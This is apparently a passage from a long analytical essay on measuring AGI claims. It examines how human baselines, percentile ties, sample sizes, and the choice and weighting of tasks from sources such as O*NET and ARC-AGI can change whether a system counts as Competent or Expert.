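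Under the thresholds in the Levels paper, GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 is Expert against February candidates, Competent against July or first-time candidates, and below Competent against those who passed. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez says that first-time candidates are the fairest group in general, but that people who passed are the right one if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. The phrase "skilled adults" seems to mean the people who passed, although those who studied law and narrowly failed also have much of the skill. The researchers who ran the original simulation rejected the re-evaluation, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

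GPT-4's percentile also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right when simply told to answer the question, and 79.5 per cent when the prompt included worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The figures for the written part are the least reliable, because the original graders had no official marking scheme and no training as bar examiners, and they compared GPT-4's work with sample answers of unknown grade.

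### Counting in standard deviations

Many benchmarks report only an average and a standard deviation for people, not each person's score. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness paper gives a way to place a system anyway. If people average μ on a task with a standard deviation of σ, and the system scores *x*, its position is

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the AIME, *z* is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. A bell curve then gives the percentile for *z*.

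| Model and test | Model's score | Human average | Standard deviation | *z* | Percentile on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 13.2 | 6.24 | 3.5 | +1.99 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 41% | 64.2% | 22.8% | −1.02 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 14.25 | 6.24 | 3.5 | +2.29 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 75% | 64.2% | 22.8% | +0.47 | 68 |

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a system's *z* values, which Morris and colleagues first limit to a range such as −3 to +3:

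*J* = √( ((*z*₁ − *z̄*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *z̄*)²) / *n* ),

where *z̄* is their average. With only two tasks this is half the distance between them, hence the 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Morris and colleagues mention a version based on medians as an alternative, because extreme results distort it less.

The percentiles depend on a bell curve, though the index itself doesn't, and the human data for ARC-AGI-1 don't look like a bell curve. The paper cites *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested 946 people on the 400 puzzles of the evaluation set and gave most of them five puzzles each. Of these people, 33.8 per cent solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7 per cent solved none, whereas a bell curve would have most people in the middle and few at the ends.

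LeGris and colleagues calculated a success rate for each of the 400 puzzles, and the 22.8 per cent is the standard deviation of those rates. It measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, not how much people differ in ability. A *z* of −1.02 therefore doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the bottom 16 per cent of people. Finding its position among people would take a score for each person, and five puzzles each give only a rough one.

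The two tests also have very different human comparison groups. The AIME contestants were middle-school and high-school students who had qualified through earlier contests, according to Areteem's *2025 AIME I Answer Key Released* (2025), and MAA's *2025-26 AIME Thresholds Are Now Available* shows that the organisers still set a qualifying score. The puzzle-solvers were workers aged 18 to 77 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Morris and colleagues label the mathematics group as experts and allow either kind of baseline, but mixing the two affects the result. Most Mechanical Turk workers would presumably score close to zero on the AIME, so using them as the baseline would push both Gemini models' mathematics scores up to the limit of +3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average *z* would then rise from 0.49 to 0.99 and its jaggedness index from 1.50 to 2.01, while Gemini 3 Pro's index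 would rise from 0.91 to 1.26.

Neither group matches the "skilled adults" of the Levels paper either, because the mathematicians are skilled but mostly minors, and the adult puzzle-solvers were not selected for skill.

### Ties and perfect scores

A system cannot outperform 99 per cent of people on a test if more than 1 per cent of them get the top score. In May 2025, 267,690 students took the American Advanced Placement exam in statistics, which has five grades. According to College Board's *AP Statistics Student Score Distributions* (2025), 17.0 per cent of them got the highest grade. A system with that grade outperforms 83.0 per cent of them, which is short of the 90 per cent that Expert requires. In biology, where College Board's *Student Score Distributions* (2025) puts 18.9 per cent in the top group, the limit is 81.1 per cent. In 3-D art and design it is 93.3 per cent, so a system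 could reach Expert but not Exceptional, which requires 99 per cent.

Finer marks would break some of these ties, but not on tasks that most people do perfectly. Suppose 95 per cent of adults make no mistakes on a task. A system that also makes none could have any of three percentiles:

- 5, if a tie counts as a loss
- 52.5, if a tie counts as half a win
- 100, if a tie counts as a win

A flawless system falls below Competent at this task if ties count as losses, and it is Exceptional, along with nearly everybody, if they count as wins. The Levels table doesn't specify how to count ties. "At least 50th percentile" is compatible with any of the three conventions, though "outperforms 100% of humans", the wording for Superhuman, suggests that ties are losses.

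Dropping the easy tasks would solve the arithmetic problem but remove some of the most informative tests. Burnell and colleagues want tasks of varied difficulty partly because some things that are easy for people are hard for AI. On those tasks, it probably makes more sense to ask whether a system does the job adequately than which percentile it reaches.

The bell-curve method doesn't account for ties. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives a *z* of +1.57, which is the 94th percentile, so no system could be rated Exceptional at the puzzles by this method. But a third of LeGris and colleagues' participants solved every puzzle they tried, so a perfect system would have outperformed at most 66 per cent of them on the puzzles they saw.

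### Outperforming everyone

Nobody can test all humans, so in practice the Superhuman threshold of "100 per cent of humans" means the best person in a sample. This threshold tends to rise as more people are recruited. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 people is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, the best of 1,000 is 3.2, and the best of a million is 4.9.

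Burnell and colleagues say in a footnote that matching the best person in the sample on all ten faculties would be a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Their text therefore uses the 99th percentile, though the caption of the corresponding illustration describes a system that beats the sample maximum. They also warn that even a very representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

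A related figure, "human best", combines the successes of different people. In LeGris and colleagues' data, 98.8 per cent of the evaluation puzzles were solved by at least one person, although the average score was 64.2 per cent. About ten people tried each puzzle, and those who solved one had usually not seen the next. The "human best" figure would probably rise if more people tried each puzzle. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, there is an 11 per cent chance that ten randomly chosen people will all fail it, since 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107.

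A system that is Superhuman on every task would have to beat the best novelist at novels and the best geometer at geometry, so no individual human could equal it. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this standard because they think it tests for something beyond human-level AI.

### How many people a baseline needs

In a sample of 50 people, each person is worth two percentage points. A system can be at 98 or 100 in such a sample, but not at 99. Beating all 50 doesn't show that it is above the 99th percentile of the wider group either. A system whose true percentile is *q*, written as a fraction, beats all *n* people in a random sample with probability

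*q*ⁿ.

A system at the 94th percentile has about a 5 per cent chance (0.94⁵⁰) of beating everyone in a random sample of 50 people. Beating all 50 therefore shows, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only that a system is above roughly the 94th percentile. A system must beat everyone in a sample of 29 to show that it is above the 90th percentile, and everyone in a sample of 299 to show that it is above the 99th.

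The median is easier to locate, but small samples still give imprecise estimates. If a system is at the true median, its measured percentile will usually be within 14 points of 50 with a sample of 50 people, and within 3 points with a sample of 1,000.

These errors can change a system's rating. Suppose a system is truly at the 55th percentile on each of ten tasks, so it should count as Competent whatever share of tasks is required. If each task has a separate sample of 50 people, the system will score at or above the 50th percentile on a given task about 80 per cent of the time. It would then have only about a 38 per cent chance of passing at least nine of the ten tasks, as a 90 per cent share requires. With 1,000 people per task, it would be almost certain to qualify. If the same 50 people did all the tasks, the errors would tend to go in the same direction, so adding tasks would do less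 to remove them.

### What baselines look like in practice

Most benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 146 papers compared the models with people on the task and 305 did not.

The baselines that do exist are often small. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task, so the only possible percentiles are 0, 50 and 100. The AI agent did worse than the better person on most tasks. That isn't strong evidence that the agent is less able than they are, because a third person of equal ability would beat both only one time in three.

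*PICon* (2026), which tests how consistently AI systems play a character in an interview, recruited 63 people in five waves by asking participants to bring in others. It stopped recruiting when the averages no longer changed significantly from one wave to the next. But each comparison was between a group and that same group plus a few people, so a significant change was unlikely from the start. Stable averages also don't show where the 90th percentile is, let alone the 99th. The paper acknowledges that this way of recruiting limits how representative the group is.

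Dropouts also make the human average uncertain. In LeGris and colleagues' study, 242 of the 946 people in the evaluation group didn't finish. The human average would be 55.9 per cent instead of 64.2 if they had failed all the puzzles they left undone, and 68.9 if they had solved them all. Even at these extremes, which LeGris and colleagues consider unrealistic, Gemini 3 Pro's 75 per cent is above the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41 per cent is below it.

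Romero and colleagues try to estimate missing human baselines with a language model. They give the model a test question, the success rate of one group of people, and descriptions of that group and a larger one, and it predicts the larger group's success rate. They checked the predictions on data where they knew the larger group's rate. On ICAR, a set of short reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points from reusing the smaller group's rate.

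The method did much worse on TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, where its predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. The predictions correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the smaller groups' unadjusted rates, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on this more international data. The errors also grew with cultural distance, which is discouraging for a method meant to cover the whole world's population.

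### Tools, time and pay

Burnell and colleagues think people should have the same tools as the AI system, and that testers should evaluate the whole system, including any tools that come with it. They recognise that this can defeat the purpose of a test, since a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. In the Levels paper, Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open and suggest that the answer depends on the task. For instance, it makes sense to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with drivers who have modern safety aids, because those are the drivers it would replace.

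Some recent human baselines already include help from AI. The two people per task in *AppSci-Bench* could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 online workers could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, but it is hard to know how much of the performance came from the people themselves. The jaggedness paper, however, assumes unaided humans.

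Scores also depend on time and pay. Those 424 workers answered about 18 questions each in 53 minutes, or about three minutes per question, for £15 an hour. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* had about four hours per task. LeGris and colleagues set no time limit and paid $10, plus a $1 bonus for solving a randomly chosen puzzle and describing the solution adequately. They describe their average as what a paid internet worker typically achieves at that rate of pay, not as a measure of human ability. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a harder successor to the ARC puzzles, 407 people came to a conference room for 90-minute sessions and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved, which gave them far more reason to persist than LeGris and colleagues' participants had.

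A model's percentile can also depend heavily on how many attempts the human comparison group gets. People averaged 64.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with three attempts per puzzle, 60.2 per cent with two and 47.8 per cent with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41 per cent is 1.02 standard deviations below the three-attempt average but only 0.29 below the one-attempt average. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts it at about the 15th percentile of people given three attempts and the 38th of people given one, though the standard deviations are doubtful.

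*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state at least how much time human participants had and what resources they could use. It warns that people with too little time, help or incentive produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a claim about AGI, the same mistake makes a system look more capable than it is. A developer who wants to announce AGI has less reason to correct this mistake than one who has to report a danger.

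### Whether the baseline has a date

The Illinois chart that puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile was four years old when OpenAI launched GPT-4. A few years probably make little difference if the comparison group works without AI, but they could make a great deal of difference if it uses AI tools. If the *AppSci-Bench* participants repeated their tasks with a better assistant, their scores would probably rise, and the percentile of an unchanged system would fall.

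With a frozen baseline, such as adults working without AI in 2025, a system that reaches a level keeps it, and scores from different years are comparable. This is what someone tracking progress needs. Over time, however, the baseline becomes less representative of current workers. An employer deciding whether to replace staff needs to know how a system compares with today's workers using today's tools.

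If people in an updated baseline can use the best AI available, they can give the task to the system under test and submit its answer. A sensible participant would rarely do much worse than the system, so the system could become superhuman at a task and still not score far above the median of its comparison group.

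## Which tasks are counted

In the Levels paper, Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up generality and what proportion of them a system must master. A threshold such as "ninety per cent of tasks" can be applied only after someone has listed the tasks, decided where one ends and the next begins, and given each a weight. Counting each task once is also a choice of weights, because it weights them all equally.

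### Why weights can produce any share

If a system passes at least one task on a list and fails at least one, the tasks can be weighted to give it any share from 0 to 1. The share S(*p*) is the total weight of the tasks the system passes, so it equals *t* when those tasks have a total weight of *t* and the failed tasks have the remaining 1 − *t*. Unless *t* is 0 or 1, this can be done with some weight on every task, without removing any task from the list.

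Profile A, the invented system that scores at or above the 50th percentile on eight of its ten tasks, passes 80 per cent of them when the tasks count equally. That share rises to 90 per cent if each passed task counts 2.25 times as much as each failed one, and falls to 50 per cent if each failed task counts four times as much as each passed one.

Weights like these would look odd in print. Dividing tasks into smaller ones has the same effect and is harder to notice.

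### Where one task ends and the next begins

If each of profile A's two failed tasks is divided into five subtasks and A fails all ten, A passes eight of 18 tasks. Its share at the 50th percentile drops from 80 to 44 per cent with no change in what it can do. If the eight passed tasks are divided instead and A passes every subtask, it passes 40 of 42, or 95 per cent, which makes it Competent even if "most tasks" means 90 per cent.

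Splitting tasks is sometimes justified, because a finer list can reveal abilities that a coarse one hides. If A passed three of the five subtasks in each task it failed, for example, its share would be 14 out of 18, or 78 per cent.

Counting domains instead of individual tasks can also change whether a system meets a threshold. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines five levels of generality by domains of tasks, and the fourth requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains. Suppose that all domains contain the same number of tasks, and that mastering a domain means passing most of its tasks. A system that passes 60 per cent of the tasks in every domain has then mastered every domain. A system that passes 51 per cent of the tasks in 51 per cent of the domains, and no other tasks, has mastered a majority of domains but passes only 26 per cent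 of all tasks.

Listing near-identical tasks causes the same problem as splitting one task into several. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives an example with three agents and three tasks. The last column below shows what happens when a fourth task repeats the third.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Average with task 3 twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 83.5 |
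| Second | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Third | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 87.75 |

The order reverses. A counting rule does only slightly better. With a pass mark of 80, the first agent's share of tasks passed falls from 67 to 50 per cent and the third's rises from 33 to 50, so the first agent's lead becomes a tie.

The obvious fix is to split a task's weight among its subtasks or copies. If each of A's ten new subtasks carries 2 per cent, A is back at 80 per cent. This works if the original tasks are known. For lists without such a record, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose placing the tasks in a space where similar tasks lie close together and calculating the weights from the distances. Every task gets some weight, very similar tasks get nearly equal weights, and adding a near-copy changes only the weights of tasks close to it.

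Splitting one weight among near-copies of a task is harder than it sounds. If one task is far from three others that are close together, the isolated task gets half the weight and the other three get a sixth each. But if two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, it seems right to split in two steps, which gives the third task a quarter and the pair an eighth each. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that the two arrangements can be almost identical and still produce these different weights. They therefore use a looser condition than exact sharing and leave the user to supply the measure of distance, so whoever decides how similar two tasks are still influences the share of tasks a system passes.

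Another method, Nash averaging, treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent and the other picks a task, and weights each task by how often the second player would choose it in equilibrium. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that repeated tasks then have no effect on the ratings, so testers can include every task they have. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method which ignores copies leaves no way to give important tasks more weight, and may end up judging agents on a handful of tasks. This objection seems strong for AGI, because if "write a report" appears under forty occupations, the repetition is evidence that many people's work includes it.

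### Four places to get a list

In their jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues compare three bases for choosing which tasks to count: cognitive abilities, practical skills, and what people actually use AI for. OpenAI's charter suggests economically valuable work as a fourth.

| Task universe | Who fixes the list | How fine it is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | psychologists, and the AI researchers who adapt their theories | about 10 to 20 abilities | skills that no human has |
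| Practical skills | the US Department of Labor (O*NET) and the European Commission (ESCO) | O*NET: 18,796 tasks, or 232 work activities; ESCO: about 14,000 skills | unpaid work, and jobs too new to have an entry |
| Economically valuable work | customers and employers, and the researchers who sample what they pay for | anything from a whole occupation to a single project | housework, care of relatives, volunteering |
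| Tasks people give to AI | users, and the companies that hold the records | anything from a single conversation to a broad category | physical work, and whatever AI does too badly for people to ask |

A list of about ten abilities is short enough to read and test, but researchers don't agree on what it should include. *A Definition of AGI* has three memory domains and one speed domain among its ten, while Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a single faculty. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though they would measure it alongside everything else, and they leave out creativity because it is hard to isolate and judge. They call their list a starting point rather than a definitive account of cognition.

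The choice of domains can change whether a model passes most of them. GPT-5 earned at least half the points in five of the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*, or 50 per cent of them. The five it failed included the three memory domains and speed. Merging the memory domains into one and dropping speed leaves seven domains, of which GPT-5 passes five, or 71 per cent.

It also isn't clear what passing a test of a cognitive ability implies. Morris and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that AI models with good scores on cognitive tests also do well at practical work.

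Lists of practical skills are closer to that work, but much longer. The O*NET database describes American occupations, partly from surveys of the people who do them. Depending on the level of detail, it lists 18,796 tasks, 232 activities, or the still broader activities used in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), 27 of which are cognitive. Morris and colleagues say that the full list is too long to test or take in, and that any short selection from it is hard to justify. Job lists also differ between countries, and AI will change them.

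Meisenbacher and Norlander (2026), in *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, show how many small decisions can go into such a list. They searched 32 million American job advertisements for 590 AI-related keywords, which produced 5.58 million sentences. Keeping only advertisements with at least three matches left 251,000 sentences. A program then sorted similar sentences into groups of at least five, a language model named each group, and the program merged groups whose names scored more than 95 per cent similar. A skill that too few advertisements mention may therefore be left out, and two skills become one if their names are similar enough. The researchers built 12 versions from each of two sets of advertisements and found that stricter filtering gave better coverage than using everything. They were not trying to measure AGI, but any share of tasks calculated from such a list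 would depend on all of these thresholds.

Definitions based on economically valuable work count the tasks people are paid to do, though researchers still choose which ones to sample. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), for instance, consists of 240 projects from 23 fields of computer-based freelance work. Freelance projects are the easiest work to hand over as a file, which makes them convenient for testing but not very typical of the economy.

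Records of what people ask AI to do reflect real use. Of the possible sets of tasks, they also make AI look most capable, because people stop asking for things that AI does badly. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, note that one chatbot conversation may cover several tasks, and that chatbot records contain only what a user can do through a chatbot. Morris and colleagues add that such records describe the past and change quickly.

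Counting physical work makes a large difference to any list of tasks based on jobs. In the Levels paper, the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" contains no such exception, although Morris and colleagues infer from the closure of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 that the company didn't mean to include robots. If a quarter of all work were physical, a system that did everything else perfectly would do 75 per cent of the total, which would meet a threshold of "most" but not one of 90 per cent.

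Skills that no human has cause the opposite difficulty. Morris and colleagues mention communicating with animals and decoding thoughts from brain signals as things a superintelligence might do. Any system that could do these at all would beat 100 per cent of people, so it would either fail such a task or pass it at the Superhuman level. Such a task could also give an infinite result on the scale behind the jaggedness index, so Morris and colleagues cap extreme values, though they admit that the cap is somewhat arbitrary. It seems right to count these skills when measuring what a system can do, but not when measuring whether it matches people.

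### Count, frequency, hours and wages

Suppose an office has two tasks. An assistant answers 30 emails a day at four minutes each, which takes two hours, and an analyst spends five hours a day writing a report. The assistant earns $20 an hour and the analyst $60. An AI system answers emails better than the assistant but can't write the report.

| Weight | Emails | Report | The system's share |
|---|---|---|---|
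| Count | 1 task | 1 task | 50% |
| Frequency | 30 times | once | 97% |
| Hours | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| Wages | $40 | $300 | 12% |

All four numbers are correct. The plain count describes the task list itself. Weighting tasks by frequency shows what a user of the system would notice, weighting them by hours shows how much labour the system could take over, and weighting them by wages shows how much of the payroll that labour represents.

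The same thing happens in real data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues looked at studies of jobs' "exposure" to AI, the share of a job's tasks that a language model could greatly speed up. The usual method counts tasks, giving half weight to those that O*NET classes as supplementary. The researchers instead recalculated exposure as a share of working time.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of working time exposed |
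|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

A massage therapist's exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take little time. An actuary has many unexposed tasks, such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, but spends most of the day on calculation and analysis. Changing the task weights replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, and nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs.

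Nobody has measured how long workers spend on each of these tasks, so the hours are estimates. O*NET's surveys record how often workers do a task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to compare pairs of tasks by how long each takes per occurrence, then solved for durations that fit the resulting ranking and add up to a seven-hour day. For 64 per cent of occupations, they had to drop part of the ranking to find a solution. In a check with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, the workers' rankings agreed moderately with the method's, about as well as individual workers agreed with each other. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 37 and 89 per cent is too large to be only estimation error.

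How often workers do a task is a poor proxy for how many hours they spend on it. In most occupations, ranking tasks by frequency and by hours produced unrelated results. In the 131 of 876 occupations where the two rankings were clearly related, the relationship was negative on average, presumably because people do short tasks often. Five of the ten earlier approaches that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list weighted tasks by something other than time, such as workers' ratings of importance.

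Exposure isn't the same as outperforming people. A second dataset contains scores for the work itself. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 office tasks, such as editing documents and building spreadsheets. They recorded how long each task took people without AI and estimated its market price. They report a plain score and two totals, one weighted by time and the other by price. Dividing these totals by the total hours (232.4) and total price ($685.60), respectively, gives shares.

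| | Equal weights | Weighted by hours | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempt | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% |

GLM-5.2 ranks first when all tasks count equally and fourth when they are weighted by hours. Weighting by hours lowers every share, including the humans', because longer tasks were harder. These figures average partial credit, so they follow a weighted mean rule rather than a counting rule. All five models are Chinese, and the table omits the leading American models, so it shows the effect of weighting better than it shows what the best available AI can do.

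Weighting tasks by price also requires choosing whose prices to use. These tasks paid about $3 per hour of work. On a worldwide list weighted by price, the same spreadsheet would count for several times more if an American office had ordered it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the value AI systems produce with the energy they use, gives each sector its share of American GDP and divides that share among occupations by employment. It uses wages to value the output but doesn't count them again in the weights. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* derives weights from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to automate. Those weights are sensible for deciding what to build, but a share of tasks calculated with them would reflect what workers want automated as much as how general a system is.

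Weights based on hours or wages also change when AI takes over work. If the office in the example lets the system answer all the emails, the assistant's two hours disappear from the statistics and the report makes up all the remaining human work. The system's share then falls from 29 per cent to zero, though its ability hasn't changed. A claim that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work therefore needs to specify the date of the work as well as of the human baseline.

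### Is generality always relative to a list?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that "this system is AGI" is not false but undefined unless the speaker specifies the tasks, how likely each is, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. Several conditions make up Majumdar's definition, and the one for breadth is

P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability over tasks drawn from a stated distribution. This is a percentile-and-share rule in other notation, if performance means the percentile reached. The threshold θ is *p*, the tolerated share of failures δ is 1 − *s*, and the probabilities of the tasks are their weights.

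Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses one task the system does well and one it does badly, and puts all the probability on one or the other. This is the earlier result about weights with *t* at 1 and at 0. The theorem is correct, but a one-task list isn't a serious test of general intelligence, and it alone doesn't show that two reasonable lists would give different results.

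To close that gap, Majumdar offers a second theorem, claiming that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy AGI status. But the proof requires shifting more of the weight than the rule allows for failures. If *s* is 90 per cent, that is more than 10 per cent of the total weight, which is not arbitrarily small.

The size of change that matters is easy to work out. Measure the distance between two weightings by the largest difference in the total weight they give to any set of tasks. The passed tasks are one such set, so if two weightings are a distance *d* apart, the system's shares under them differ by at most *d*. A system with a share of S(*p*) therefore keeps its level under every weighting closer than S(*p*) − *s*. Profile A, at 80 per cent, remains Competent at a 60 per cent share unless more than 20 points of weight move. Only a system sitting exactly on the threshold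 can lose its level through a tiny change. (Splitting A's failed tasks wasn't tiny: it raised their weight from 20 to 56 per cent.)

A system that passes every task on a list has a share of 100 per cent, whatever the weights. Majumdar rejects definitions that require this because someone could defeat them by adding a single task chosen to make systems fail. Weights also don't matter when comparing a model with its predecessor if the newer model passes every task the older one passed, and more, because its share is never lower.

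Majumdar also proves that no finite test can settle whether a system is AGI for every possible distribution of tasks. The difficulty comes from having to cover every distribution. If the distribution is known and testers draw tasks from it at random, they can use ordinary statistics. For example, a system that fails tasks carrying more than 10 per cent of the weight has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all of 50 randomly chosen tasks. Another theorem shows that no program can decide from a system's code whether it is AGI, but testers judge systems by running them.

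Majumdar's argument supports only a demand for precision, which the corollaries state more modestly than the abstract does. A claim is well defined if it specifies a distribution or a limited class of distributions. Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI's arrival a category error, but that is true only of forecasts that leave the tasks vague. The forecasting question with the model Ferrari specifies its tasks, so it has an answer, even if people disagree about whether completing them would amount to AGI. The argument also applies to people, as Majumdar accepts. Human abilities fit a particular environment, so most adults would fail a list of large multiplications.

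### Who picks the tasks

Whether a system meets a "most tasks" threshold can depend on which tasks are counted, so people who want a particular result have a reason to choose tasks that produce it. Suppose a system passes 60 of 100 tasks. A company that reports only 20 of the passes can truthfully claim a pass rate of 100 per cent on those tasks, and a critic who reports only 20 of the 40 failures can truthfully claim a rate of zero.

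Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also determines when it can be said to have arrived, which can affect company valuations, contracts and regulation. People should judge a criterion whose author profits from it as they would a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, though the profit doesn't make the criterion wrong. The proposed audit therefore examines who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies the results, and who may revise the threshold.

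Reasonable choices in building a test can make it unrepresentative of the work it samples. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,715 tasks that office workers had suggested. Experts kept the 595 that were realistic and clearly specified, then the 282 that were long and difficult enough but still feasible, and the researchers chose 100 of those. They also removed requirements too subjective to check reliably. The resulting test contains no easy tasks and little that depends on taste, so completing a given share of it doesn't mean completing the same share of office work.

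Because nobody can list everything a general system might do, Morris and colleagues propose what they call a living benchmark in the Levels paper. It should include a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new tasks. A system that passes most of the benchmark at a given level, including tasks that testers have added, counts as having that level of generality for practical purposes. There might still be tests it would fail, but by then the remaining failures should be too unusual to matter.

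The result depends heavily on the procedure for agreeing on tasks. If testers add only tasks that they know the system fails, they can make the unweighted share of tasks passed as low as they like. A system that passes 90 of 100 tasks drops to 82 per cent after ten such additions and to 45 per cent after a hundred. Fixing the weights of broad categories limits this effect. Suppose the 100 tasks belong to ten categories of equal weight and the system passes nine out of ten in each. Testers who flood one category with failures can bring its share down to nearly zero, but the overall share stays above 81 per cent. A developer who floods one category with easy passes can likewise raise the overall share to no more than 91 per cent.

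### Fixing the frame, hiding the tasks, reporting a range

Survey researchers choose whom to interview by drawing at random from a complete list, called a sampling frame. For AGI, the frame could be all the non-physical tasks in O*NET, with weights published before anyone tests a system. If the true share of tasks a system can do is 80 per cent, a random draw of 100 tasks will usually give an estimate within 8 points, and a draw of 1,000 within about 2.5. Random selection prevents both claimants and critics from choosing convenient examples. People can still dispute the frame, but they can do so before they know who benefits.

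Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets, with an independent third party checking both the tasks and the results. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, and if a model has already seen the answers, its score is a poor measure of its ability. Private tests prevent developers from preparing for particular questions, but they don't help with choosing the universe of tasks. A secret test drawn from a narrow list is still narrow, and outsiders who can't see the tasks have to trust the auditor about what they cover.

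When reasonable people would weight tasks differently, testers can report the share under several sets of weights. The British civil service study *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) does this for a single job advertisement. Advertisements tend to list the main duties first, so its estimate gives each duty three quarters of the weight of the one before, which puts the job's exposure to AI at 0.444. Equal weights give 0.433, and halving the weight at each step gives 0.493. Comparing the three figures shows that the choice of weights matters little for this job.

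A range is also simple to calculate for a counting rule. Suppose a system passes *k* of *n* tasks, and everyone agrees that no task deserves more than *r* times the weight of another. Its share is lowest when the failed tasks all have the larger weight and highest when the passed tasks do, so it must lie between

*k* / (*k* + *r*(*n* − *k*)) and *rk* / (*rk* + *n* − *k*).

For profile A at the 50th percentile, the limits are 67 and 89 per cent when *r* is 2. A is therefore Competent if the required share is 60 per cent and not Competent if it is 90 per cent, whichever of these weightings is used. The weighting affects the result only if the required share lies between the two limits. When *r* is 3, the limits widen to 57 and 92 per cent, so both results depend on the weighting.

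## How many tasks: "most", 90 per cent or all

Profile A, the invented system that reaches the 50th percentile on eight of its ten tasks, is Competent if "most tasks" means at least 60 per cent, but not if it means at least 90 per cent. The Levels paper supports both readings, and one passage in it suggests a stricter rule than either.

### Four wordings in one paper

Morris and colleagues' rule requires a minimum performance "over most tasks". In a later section on testing, they write that a system which passes "the majority" of an AGI benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality. They hesitate to name a percentage and mention "at least 90%" only as an example of such a rule, but they expect the right figure to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100. They add that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately is enough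 to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level.

Suppose three systems take a benchmark of 100 tasks. The first passes 60 and fails many everyday tasks. The second passes 92, and its eight failures are all in obscure specialisms. The third passes 99 but can't read a clock face.

| Requirement | Passes 60 | Passes 92 | Passes 99, can't read a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most tasks" or "the majority" | yes | yes | yes |
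| At least 90% | no | yes | yes |
| No failure on a task people can typically do | no | yes | no |

The last row is a minimum rule (a share of 100 per cent) that applies only to everyday tasks, so a system must pass every one of them. It isn't a stricter version of the row above, since the system with 99 passes fails and the system with 92 succeeds. It also uses a different standard from the rest of the paper, because "adequately" is not a percentile.

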